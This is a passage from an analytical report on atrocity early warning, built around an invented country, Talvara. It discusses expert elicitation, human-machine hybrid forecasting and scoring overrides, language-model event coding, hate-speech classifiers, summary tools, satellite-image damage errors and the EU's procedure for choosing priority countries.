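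Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting experts' judgements before they influence each other. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a facilitator asks each expert privately for an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator then circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise their estimates in private, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the group and easier for people to change their minds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts an open discussion between two private estimates. Participants use the discussion to share evidence and check that they understand the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know.

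If five specialists put Talvara's risk at 2, 4, 5, 8 and 30 percent, the linear average is about 10 percent, the log-odds average is 6.5 percent and the median is 5 percent. The median would be the same if the highest answer were 9 percent. It is a common choice in the research on pooling language models' forecasts that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reviews. Before choosing a method, the facilitator should find out why one person said 30. If she alone has heard about a list of victims, the others should probably move their estimates towards hers. If she thought the question included killings by a neighbouring army, she should revise her answer.

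Some recent evidence on group discussion comes from language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which deliberation made groups of different models more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of groups of copies of one model. In another study, giving each model separate evidence prevented herding. If people behave similarly, a Talvara panel would gain more from adding a trader or a priest than from adding a sixth political scientist.

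Food-crisis analysts use two processes to classify the severity of food insecurity. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) places areas on a five-phase scale that ends in famine, and its analysts weigh the evidence together until they reach a consensus. FEWS NET uses a comparable scale but relies on scenarios written by experts. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning models predicted the two systems' classifications about equally well. This does not show which process is more accurate, because the study tested each set of predictions against that system's own classifications.

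IPC analyses usually involve government officials, UN agencies and aid organisations. Their agreement is valuable when funds are needed quickly, because the people who must respond have already accepted the finding. But a consensus can hide disagreement, and in atrocity warning, seeking one could give a suspected perpetrator a say in the result. A Delphi panel can instead report the disagreement, for example that its median estimate was 5 percent but one member estimated 30 percent, and give that member's reasons.

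### Tests of hybrid forecasting

Benjamin and colleagues ran their experiment as part of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA completed in 2020. They improved accuracy by about 10 percent, mostly through a bigger crowd and better averaging. To see how machine support affected individuals, they randomly assigned 547 participants to three versions of their platform. All three versions provided historical data where it existed. Two also showed a statistical forecast for 177 of the 398 questions, and one of those two let participants adjust the model.

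Seeing the model's forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Participants rarely used the controls for adjusting the model. When people could see the model's forecasts, the average of their forecasts had a Brier score 6 percent better than the average from people who could not. Including the model's forecast in the average improved the score by a further 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

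The best system gave one model forecast the same weight as the forecasts of eight average participants on questions with a clear data series, and four on other questions. The model therefore mattered most where few people had answered. When the researchers removed participants at random, including the model's forecasts limited the loss of accuracy. This may be the most relevant result for early warning, because an office that ranks 168 countries will have several specialists for some and none for many others.

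The models in that competition were simple. Several of today's AI forecasters match superforecasters on a public test, though the human predictions in that test date from 2024 (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a negligible margin. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the ten best, so adding more forecasters does not always help.

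Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one improved the forecasts in one recent trial and worsened them in another. Tiwari and colleagues combined four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best language model's errors were 25 percent larger than those of the existing forecasts, yet the combination was 3.35 percent better than the existing forecasts alone. The gain was about 4 percent on 72 questions that used ACLED's conflict data, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few questions. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new business ventures. The best language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, which fell to 0.67 when they were combined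 with the best human's. The two results are compatible, because Tiwari and colleagues learned their weights from past errors, while the tournament used simple rules that ignored them.

Another approach is to give forecasters an AI assistant. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, compared an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice with one designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Since even poor advice helped, part of the benefit may have come from discussing the question, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

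In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) found large differences in forecasting scores in a pilot with 78 people. Scores ran from 0 to 100, lower scores were better, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 25. People without AI averaged 14.7 and the models alone 5.5. Nine participants who questioned the model and reasoned with it averaged 3.8, better than any of the four models. Another nine, who used it to check a guess they had already made, averaged 31.7. The groups were tiny and Ming sorted people into them afterwards, so the way they used the model may not have caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that if analysts are asked for a first judgement, someone else or a formula should combine it with the model's estimate, because the analysts may only look for confirmation.

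For yes-or-no decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose that a person and a machine decide independently, and that a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

If each person is right 70 percent of the time and the machine 75 percent, the procedure is right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for a majority vote of three people. The researchers also reanalysed six sets of real decisions, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than the majority vote and needed at least 28 percent fewer human judgements, but the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure.

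A ministry might still use the procedure for its watch list, because every decision would have the support of at least one person. It could also set the model's threshold so low that the model's output always counts as a vote to include a country. Talvara would then stay off the list only if two analysts independently voted to leave it off. This would suit a ministry that worries more about missing an onset than about raising a false alarm.

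### Scoring the overrides

An office needs a log of overrides to find out whether its analysts improve on the model. Each entry should give the date, the model's estimate, the analyst's private first estimate, the final figure, the reason for the change and the evidence behind it. The log should also include cases where an analyst considered a change but decided against it.

The office can then compare Brier scores. If an analyst raises Talvara from 5 to 14 percent and no onset follows, her score is 0.039 and the model's is 0.005. If an onset does follow, hers is 1.48 and the model's is 1.81. Her score is worse than the model's by 0.034 in the first case and better by 0.33 in the second, so one onset offsets nine or ten similar overrides with no onset. A year's comparison between the analysts and the model may therefore depend on a single country.

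The Brier score differs little between very low forecasts. When an onset occurs, a forecast of 1 percent scores 1.96, and a forecast of 5 percent, five times higher, scores 1.81. The logarithmic score, −ln p for an event that happened, separates them more, at 4.6 and 3.0. An office could report both scores.

Onsets are so rare that it takes years to learn whether analysts' changes improve on the model's estimates. If analysts raised the estimate from 5 to 14 percent in 20 separate cases, about three onsets should follow if the analysts were right and one if the model was. But even if the model were right, there would be about a one-in-four chance of two or more onsets, and if the analysts were right, there would be about a one-in-five chance of one or none. An office that changed five estimates a year would need four years to accumulate 20 cases and two more to learn how the last of them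 turned out.

The office can learn sooner from the reasons recorded in the log. An analyst may have written that a rating was out of date, that the election would not take place by March, or that the militia was buying trucks. Her colleagues can check such claims within months, and an analyst whose reasons often turn out to be false should probably have less freedom to change estimates.

### Easier targets

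Forecasters can also practise by predicting more frequent events, such as 100 civilian deaths in a year, or the number of deaths next month. They would get hundreds of results a year, enough to estimate weights and see who forecasts well.

Work on predicting food crises shows the limits of this. Machefer and colleagues tried to predict when an area would reach phase 3 (crisis) or worse, reach phase 4 (emergency) or worse, or deteriorate into crisis. Only the predictions of phase 3 or worse were satisfactory, because the other two outcomes made up less than 5 percent of cases in half of the tests. Of the three outcomes, deterioration into crisis is closest to what an early warning office wants to foresee.

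Skill at forecasting deaths in continuing wars may also not carry over to forecasting onsets. Errors in event counts are another problem. Benjamin and colleagues found that technical faults had spoiled some of the data series they built from ACLED's records. The best proxies are probably steps toward a mass killing in a particular country. For Talvara, analysts could forecast whether the mayor will still be in office in June, or whether the militia will set up roadblocks in the district.

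### When prevention works

If the ministry sends a mediator to Talvara and no mass killing begins, the log will show a false alarm. If 100 countries each had a true risk of 14 percent and mediation halved it, we would expect seven onsets instead of 14. Of the 93 countries without an onset, 86 would have had none anyway. Mediation would have prevented seven mass killings, but the chance that it prevented one in any given country among those 93 would be only about 7.5 percent (7/93).

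Most flagged countries were never going to have an onset, so the office can't excuse its false alarms by claiming that it prevented the killing. But if it scores all of them as errors, it will penalise the analysts whose warnings led to effective action. Effective action can also mislead the modellers. If governments act mainly in the countries with the highest estimates, the modellers will see fewer onsets there than predicted and may wrongly conclude that the estimates were too high.

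Analysts can reduce the problem by giving two forecasts, such as 14 percent if nobody intervenes and 7 percent if the mediator goes. The office can then score the forecast whose condition was met, but it will never learn whether the other was right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

Comparing countries that received a mediator with those that did not would be better evidence, but governments presumably send mediators where the situation looks worst or where they have influence. There are also far too few countries. Even if officials assigned mediators at random, they would need about 300 flagged countries in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 14 to 7 percent. In a single country, the most useful evidence may come from asking people afterwards. A militia member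 in Talvara might say that his commander had set a date for the attack and then called it off after meeting the mediator.

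## Language models and image analysis in the analyst's work

Between field visits, an analyst follows the invented country of Talvara through far more news reports, social media posts and satellite images than she can review herself. Language models can do much of the reading for her, but she still has to check their output. The checks she makes and the errors she misses depend on the task.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What a person can check | What tends to escape |
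|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | A stream of articles and messages | The reports worth reading | Whether the selected reports are relevant | Relevant reports that the model discarded |
| Coding events | A description of one incident | The type of event, the actors, the death toll | The label against the description | A steady lean for or against one side |
| Judging hostile speech | Posts in local languages | Flagged posts, often translated | Whether the flagged posts are hostile | New code words |
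| Summarising | Many reports on one situation | A few pages of prose | Each claim against its source | Omissions, and bad sources that look sound |
| Reading satellite images | An image, or a before-and-after pair, and a question | A judgement about damage | The image itself | Damage in places with no history of it |
| Forecasting | A question and recent news | A probability | The facts behind the forecast | A wrong probability, since the outcome comes too late |

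### Sorting and coding reports

An analyst who reads only the reports a model has selected will notice the irrelevant ones but not the relevant ones it discarded. An early warning office should therefore tolerate many irrelevant reports to avoid missing the only one from a remote district. Developers can use *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of violent events in the Horn of Africa, to test whether a model recognises relevant reports and the type of event they describe.

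Event coding is the next step. Muki and Owolabi gave six language models descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024. The models sorted each event into one of six categories, such as battle, protest or violence against civilians, and an answer was correct if it matched ACLED's own code. The four general-purpose models were right 65 to 79 percent of the time on Nigeria and 62 to 70 percent on Cameroon. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, which the researchers had trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED, were right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

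The general-purpose models were very small by 2026 standards, and the leading models would probably do better. But the test was easier than real coding, because ACLED's staff had already found each incident, reconciled the reports about it and written a clean description. And because the two adapted models were trained on ACLED's codes, their scores measure how well they reproduce ACLED's decisions, including any mistakes.

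For atrocity warning, the direction of the errors matters more than the overall score, because only the deliberate killing of civilians counts towards a mass killing. One of the small models, Gemma, labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians, but labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles. Anyone who relied on it would overestimate the killing of civilians. Of the two adapted models, one confused the two categories only three times and the other four, counting errors in both directions.

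Another general-purpose model, Mistral, recognised attacks on civilians in Nigeria 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out. Muki and Owolabi also emphasise that every model applied the "violence against civilians" label less often to events involving the state, by up to 36 points. This is weaker evidence of bias because it does not account for the correct labels. If other armed groups really did attack civilians more often, an unbiased model would show a gap too. AfroConfliBERT's gap in recognising real attacks in Nigeria was only four points and could be due to chance.

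Wording also affected the labels. Adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian event descriptions changed 21 percent of the labels, while neutral edits, such as replacing Monday with Tuesday, changed 4 percent. The study's most dramatic figure, a 67 percent change after adding "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six trials. Some of the changes were defensible, since a human coder might also take "unprovoked" as a sign that an event was an attack rather than a battle. But armies and rebels choose such words deliberately in their statements, so if a system codes many reports from one side's press office, its labels may reflect that side's view of the war.

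Analysts can divide the work with a model by accepting the labels it gives with high confidence and reviewing the rest themselves. In Nigeria, the general-purpose model best suited to this approach gave high-confidence labels to 84 percent of events, and 89 percent of those labels were right. In Cameroon, people would have to review about 47 percent of events to keep accuracy on the others above 80 percent. Even in Nigeria, about 94 of every 1,000 events would keep a wrong label that nobody reviews.

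### Hostile speech and local meaning

Judging hostile speech takes knowledge that a translation does not supply. In Sudan, the Arabic term for "the wonderful ones" became an ethnic slur during the war. A translator would translate it correctly but miss the threat, and a native speaker who had not been following the conversation online might miss it too.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that the peacebuilding organisation Build Up developed with two groups of local practitioners, one Kenyan and one Sudanese. The six people in the Kenyan group came from civil society, government peace bodies, the media and content moderation. The five in the Sudanese group included researchers, an investigator who documents human rights abuses, election specialists and youth activists.

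The Kenyan group first chose to look for polarising language, such as dehumanisation and calls to violence, and the Sudanese group chose hate speech. At least three people independently labelled each post as "not", "potentially" or "definitely" an example. The other annotators then reviewed the posts marked as positive, and the group discussed the cases they disagreed on most. Cheboi and colleagues calculated agreement between annotators after each round, but the white paper does not report the values.

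The published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct roughly what each classifier found on posts held back from training.

| Test | Classifier | Posts flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 355 hateful posts | Build Up's | about 325 | about 138 | about 217 |
| Sudan, 355 hateful posts | Best generic Arabic model | about 322 | about 93 | about 262 |
| Sudan, 355 hateful posts | Keyword list | about 267 | about 35 | about 320 |
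| Kenya, 64 polarising posts | Build Up's | 27 | 10 | 54 |
| Kenya, 64 polarising posts | Best generic model | 86 | 21 | 43 |

The Sudanese classifier found four times as many hateful posts as the keyword list the same practitioners had used before, but it still missed six in ten. Its 92 percent accuracy does not show that it works well, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored slightly higher. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1, was 0.673, compared with 0.606 for the best generic model. In Kenya, the generic model scored higher, 0.635 to 0.606.

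These results only partly support the claim that local participation makes a classifier more accurate. Build Up's models had an advantage in both tests because the same people had labelled the training and test posts using their own definition. The Kenyan model was still outperformed, probably because its training data contained only 70 polarising posts, compared with 349 hateful posts in Sudan. Cheboi and colleagues also describe the numerical differences in Sudan as not significant.

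Several annotators said that arguing over disputed posts had shown them how their own background shaped their judgement. The work was also harder on the annotators than they had expected, particularly the Sudanese, some of whom were reading about atrocities in their own country soon after they happened. An office that hires people to check such material has to limit their sessions and offer support, so they will spend only part of their working hours on review. It also has to keep employing them, because code words change and a classifier can be out of date within months.

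Several annotators worried that a government could use the same tools for surveillance. A classifier that finds threats against a community can also find that community's activists if it is retrained with different labels.

### How the language of a question changes the answer

A language model can give different answers to the same factual question when it is asked in different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. The estimates averaged 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

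The model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew compared with seven in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Some of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

An analyst could not have corrected the bias by trusting the model's answers in the victims' language or by averaging its answers in the two languages. For strikes that the Arabic press had covered, the death tolls in the press matched those in the Uppsala conflict data, but the model's Arabic answers were well above both. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that the model confused individual strikes with deadlier ones or with running totals for a whole war.

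GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and it relied on its training data. A current system that looks up reports of a strike should confuse fewer events, although its answer will still depend on which reports it finds. Steinert and Kazenwadel saw the same differences between languages in a small check with GPT-4. More recently ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions about antisemitism. The English answers were consistently more complete and better grounded than the Persian ones, which often failed to mention the current conflict in Iran. The subject is different and an advocacy group graded the answers, but the result suggests that differences between languages persist in newer models.

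### Drafting a situation summary with GANNET

GANNET SituationHub, a system from the humanitarian data organisation Data Friendly Space, summarises crises using a limited set of sources that people choose. Software retrieves passages relevant to a question, and a language model drafts a summary from them. Analysts can change or reject the draft before publication. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* describes how this worked in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories.

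After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the system automatically took in government propaganda that was written and laid out like ordinary crisis updates. Some of it reached the analytical output. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which knew the local media, flagged it, and staff removed it. In another case, a tagging error led the system to cite a UNICEF document on the right crisis for information that came from a similar document about Cameroon. A reader could have caught the tagging error by opening the cited source, but that check would not have exposed the propaganda, because the summary matched it.

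When reporting on the Palestinian territories, the system kept describing Gaza and the West Bank together, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza. Such a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The team reconfigured the system to report on each governorate separately. A national summary of Talvara could mislead in the same way, by describing moderate tension across the country when one district is close to an attack.

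Vocabulary was harder to settle because some sources wrote "occupation forces" where others wrote "Israeli military". The organisation also decided not to name certain groups, to protect staff and keep access to people in need, and Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that this made the text less accurate. That may be reasonable when the summary is used to plan food deliveries, but a warning of mass killing has to say who is likely to carry it out. An atrocity analyst who uses a humanitarian summary should therefore find out what it deliberately leaves out.

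Mahanta and Johnson write from inside the organisation and give no count of drafts, corrections or errors found after publication. Their examples show that review caught some serious mistakes, but not how many it missed.

Reviewing a GANNET draft is different from reviewing the work of an event coder such as AfroConfliBERT. The coder turns one description into one label, so a supervisor can recode 200 events and calculate an error rate. A draft contains dozens of claims, and it can mislead through emphasis or omission even if each claim is true. GANNET's developers can assign more review to outputs with greater consequences, such as those that guide the distribution of aid, while Muki and Owolabi would assign it according to the model's confidence. Consequences are the better guide for prose, because a model's prose is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. They would also help with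 event coding, where an office could have a person check every event from the five countries it is studying in depth, however confident the model was.

### Satellite images and the names of places

Satellite images can show burned houses in places that no journalist can reach, but not who burned them or whether anyone was inside. Analysts can now ask a language model about an image in plain words, usually after telling it where the image comes from. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how stating the location affects the model's answer.

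Researchers tested 27 models, including some of the leading ones, on 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters. In each pair, one image showed intact buildings and the other showed damage in the same area. The researchers asked the models whether each image showed damaged buildings, and changed only a sentence that named the place and never mentioned a disaster.

| Place named in the question | Damage reported where there was none | Real damage detected |
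|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The true place, known for a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place not known for disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Adding the date of the disaster raised false reports to 21.6 percent. Showing the models a "before" image alongside the "after" image, as professional damage mappers do, roughly tripled the effect of the place name. This effect seems to come from what the models learned from text. It was greater for disasters they had learned more about, and in models with public weights it disappeared for recent disasters they did not recognise.

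Leaving out the place name does not solve the problem, because models infer the location from the image. Chen and colleagues tested models on 204 images of residential areas in 34 countries, none with visible damage. For scenes from peaceful countries, models with public weights reported damage 19 percent of the time when they inferred a country with recent armed conflict, and 7 percent when they inferred a peaceful one. For images of undamaged parts of Khartoum, 46 percent of answers reported damage. False reports were more strongly associated with dry landscapes than with the inferred country.

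The models missed more real damage when they treated an image as coming from a place with no record of disaster. That is a problem for countries like Talvara, where an onset would surprise people most. Structural models have a similar weakness, because a peaceful history lowers their estimates. An office that uses both kinds of model may therefore be least likely to notice the first burned village in a country it already ranks too low. The experiment covered damage to buildings, mostly from disasters rather than massacres, and involved no human analysts, so the size of the effect in conflict monitoring is still unknown.

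The usual safeguards did not work well. Telling the models to rely only on the image reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but also lowered their detection rate for real damage by 21 points. A majority vote of all 27 models left an effect of 12.3 points, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Their median stated confidence was 85 out of 100 for false alarms caused by the place name and 90 for correct detections, so it was little help in telling the two apart.

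Chen and colleagues asked the model each question with and without the place name and withheld any answer that changed. This left 16.5 percent of cases unanswered, which they count as a drawback, but an analyst could review those cases herself. The method therefore looks more useful for an office with analysts than for a fully automatic system. The analyst would still miss errors that come from the model inferring the location on its own, so she should also inspect some images on which both answers agreed.

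### What silence in the data can mean

Geographic AI learns patterns from maps, images and incident locations, and uses them to estimate where violence may happen next. *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, a reflection from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health by a graduate trainee who built warning maps for South Sudan, describes incident records that arrived without documentation and others that coded the victim's sex as a number without explaining the code. The trainee's larger concern was that a model might learn where people can report violence rather than where it happens.

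Suppose two districts each have 20 attacks in a year, but monitors record 80 percent of them in the first district and 10 percent in the second. A model using the resulting counts of 16 and two would rate the first district eight times as dangerous. It would also look accurate in a test, because the next year's records would come from the same monitors and show the same gap. Dividing the second district's count by 0.1 would recover the 20 attacks, but the share of attacks that monitors record is usually unknown.

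A district with no incidents on the map may be peaceful. It may also have poor phone service, as El Geneina did, or the person who used to send reports may have fled or become afraid. The reports may exist in a language the system does not read, or the residents may have already left.

When reports of violence from a district stop, an analyst can start to work out why by looking for ordinary news. If market prices, clinic figures and football results have also stopped, she has probably lost her source of information and should try to reach someone by another route. If they continue, the district may be calm, or people may feel safe reporting only prices. In either case, the software should enter "No information since 3 March" rather than a zero, because this is more accurate and gives the analyst a reason to call.

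Recorded events can hide uncertainty too. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) shows that 76 percent of the 293,658 events it examines in the Uppsala data have a single fatality estimate from a trusted source. For these events, the dataset's low, best and high figures are identical, even though the source may have miscounted. A language model that extracts the number correctly will repeat any error in the source without indicating that the figure is uncertain.

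### Checking more text than anyone can read

If a system drafts a daily summary for each of 30 countries, with 20 factual claims in each, and checking one claim against its source takes two minutes, checking all 600 would take 20 hours a day. An analyst with six hours can check fewer than a third, and she will be tempted to skim the drafts and check only what seems odd. That can miss a claim taken from the wrong country's report, which reads exactly like the claims around it. Skimming works with a tired human author, whose mistakes often come with clumsy sentences. Mahanta and Johnson warn that fluent text encourages readers to trust it more than they should.

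To estimate the system's reliability, the analyst does better to check claims at random than to follow her suspicions. If she checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, because at 5 percent she would have only about a one-in-20 chance of finding none (0.95^60). But a 5 percent error rate would still mean 30 errors a day in the system's 600 daily claims. The office can use a sample to decide whether to keep using the system, but sampling does almost nothing to correct a particular summary, so someone has to check every important claim in the pages that go to the committee.

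The analyst should also check a random sample of the posts that the classifier did not flag. In Build Up's Sudanese test, roughly 5 percent of these posts were hateful, so a sample of 100 would have contained about five. In Kenya, about 1 percent of unflagged posts were polarising, and a sample of 100 would have contained none about a third of the time. Finding rare errors requires larger samples, and the posts that matter most for atrocity warning may be very rare.

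Links to sources make each check faster if they lead to the exact passage rather than to a 60-page report. The analyst can use them to catch invented claims and misfiled documents, but not to tell whether a source is propaganda or whether the draft left something out. To find omissions, she can read two or three of the original reports before reading the draft and note what she would have included.

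An analyst can start a second-language check by asking a language model the same question in the languages of both sides and comparing the answers. A large difference is a reason to go back to the sources. Similar answers can still be wrong, since GPT-3.5 gave death tolls that were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew. Someone who reads the language should therefore also look at some original posts without a translation beside them. Using another language model as the reviewer costs less, but the failed vote among 27 image readers shows that it may share the first model's mistakes.

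### Forecasting against experts

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are among the systems that match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals led the best team of bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, according to Wilson, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

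Open contests show the same trend. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with a company that enters such contests, but the rankings are public.

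Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human teams, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and they usually do better in teams. Few of the questions resemble the unfamiliar political crises that governments ask about. Some systems may also be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

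The complaint about old human forecasts largely doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals there were competing in 2026. The concern that systems copy market prices is harder to dismiss. Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given. The superforecasters' median was one of the 527, so humans share this weakness with machines. The concern matters for Talvara because no market exists there, and a system would have no price to copy.

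There is some evidence that language models can help in places that few people follow. Tiwari and colleagues found that their models contributed larger corrections where markets were thinly traded or crowds were small. Those models were older and could not search the news.

None of these results gives a separate score for the onset of war or mass killing. ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED's event counts, but its ranking combines them with questions about topics such as share prices and weather. Researchers have begun to study conflict forecasting with language models, including Nemkova and colleagues (2025), whose work Muki and Owolabi cite.

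Language models' forecasts of mass killing are especially hard to test. The Early Warning Project could back-test its statistical model on past events, but a language model's training data includes accounts of Rwanda, Darfur and the Rohingya, so its forecasts of those events would be partly recall. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ended, and they acknowledge that this cannot rule out leaks. Because about two mass killings begin worldwide each year, a model whose training data ended 12 months ago can be fairly tested on only about two onsets. An office can at least start a record now by having a system make forecasts for all 168 countries every month and storing the answers unaltered.

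### Human review if the machine forecasts better

The most common argument for human review is that a person will improve the estimate. That argument would mostly fail if the forecasting record eventually showed that the machine predicts onsets better than analysts do. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments found that when a machine outperformed people, people working with it did worse, on average, than the machine alone. An analyst with no information beyond the system's news should then leave its probability unchanged, even if she strongly disagrees.

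An analyst who has information the system lacks, such as what a mayor said on the phone, still has a reason to change its estimate. But unless her notes would endanger a source, she may do better to add them to the system and let it recalculate than to adjust the estimate by hand.

People would still have to gather unpublished information. A forecasting system can recommend interviewing a militia member's cousin in Talvara, but she may speak only to someone she trusts.

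Checking the inputs is still worthwhile because a government planning an attack has a strong motive to plant false reports in the sources that a warning system reads. In forecasting contests, by contrast, the questions concern events that hardly anyone is trying to hide from the forecasters. In Myanmar, people with local knowledge caught propaganda that the software missed. Mahanta and Johnson go further and claim that algorithms cannot assess credibility in political contexts. An office can test this by mixing known propaganda into a set of real reports and comparing how well the system and its analysts detect it. If the system does better, this reason for review fails as well.

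Other reasons for involving people do not depend on the forecast's accuracy. People have to decide whose deaths the forecast will cover and how many false alarms to accept for each early warning, and someone has to answer for the consequences. They can do this without approving every probability.

The people a system describes may also have a claim to take part in it. University of Notre Dame (2026) warns that many uses of AI turn participation "into a proxy rather than a practice", by replacing contact with people with summaries and predictions about them. Developers could build a hate speech classifier from synthetic posts, with rules that no affected community had seen, and use another model to check the results. Even if that classifier scored higher than Build Up's, the Sudanese annotators could reasonably object that outsiders had decided what counts as a threat against them.

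This argument concerns fairness, and Cheboi and colleagues concede that better classifiers do not necessarily lead to better outcomes for peace. The argument also doesn't require annotators to read thousands of hateful posts a month. They could write the definition, settle disputed cases and audit a random sample, while the machine classifies the rest.

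## How an institution takes a ranking to a decision

An office can have good forecasts and capable analysts but no agreed way to decide which countries to act on. The European Union's current rules for this are in the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023). They apply to the conflict early warning system that the Commission runs with the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The system covers violent conflict in general, which includes mass atrocities under the definition in the Commission's *EU conflict Early Warning System* (2017). Each year officials start from a statistical ranking, choose up to ten countries or regions, analyse them, write action plans and monitor what follows.

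### From 140 countries to ten

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, supplies the ranking from its Global Conflict Risk Index, a structural model that forecasts risk up to four years ahead. The EEAS conflict prevention team adds information that the model lacks, including intelligence assessments, notes on recent developments and ACLED's event data. The team and Commission departments together propose up to 20 countries or regions, which should be in the index's top three risk categories. The lowest of these is "moderate-low", so a country can qualify without a high score. Officials also consider whether the EU has strong interests and influence, could do something useful, and already runs aid programmes there.

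Regional and thematic departments comment on the list in writing. Directors from the EEAS and the Commission then meet and cut it to no more than ten. Their superiors approve the result and inform the EU's delegations, which are its embassies. Finally, the EEAS presents the choices to the member states in the Political and Security Committee.

Under the 2023 rules, the first list is limited to 20 cases and the yearly priorities to ten. Departments can request up to five more priorities during the year, so the total can reach 15. Before 2023 the system selected only five or six countries a year. Bressan's text correctly has managers choosing ten cases from a list of 20, but her diagram seems to give 20 as the number of priorities, since it shows a decision on "20 annual priority cases".

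| Step | Who acts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Joint Research Centre | The data and the model |
| First list, up to 20 | EEAS conflict prevention team and Commission departments | Which countries to propose, and for what type of analysis |
| Consultation | Regional and thematic departments | Nothing directly, but they can argue for or against a country |
| Selection, up to 10 | Directors | Which countries stay on the list |
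| Approval | Secretary-general or directors-general | Whether to accept the selection |
| Additions, up to 5 a year | EEAS managing directorates and Commission departments | They can request a country after the yearly selection |
| Planning the analysis | Delegation and headquarters | The type of analysis, its format and its timetable |
| Action plan | Delegation, then a steering group of heads of division | The findings and recommendations |
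| Follow-up | Delegation and member states' embassies | The recommendations, in the light of progress |

If Talvara, the invented country, were in this process, nobody could change its score after the first step. A director who thought the index was wrong could only keep Talvara on the list or take it off. The model's forecasts therefore stay unchanged, and researchers can score them later. But a director might drop Talvara because she thinks the danger is small or because the EU has no influence there, and the rules do not require her to record which. If a mass killing followed, nobody could tell whether the forecast or the priorities had been wrong. The list is cut from 20 countries to ten, so explaining each removal in one sentence would take only ten sentences a year.

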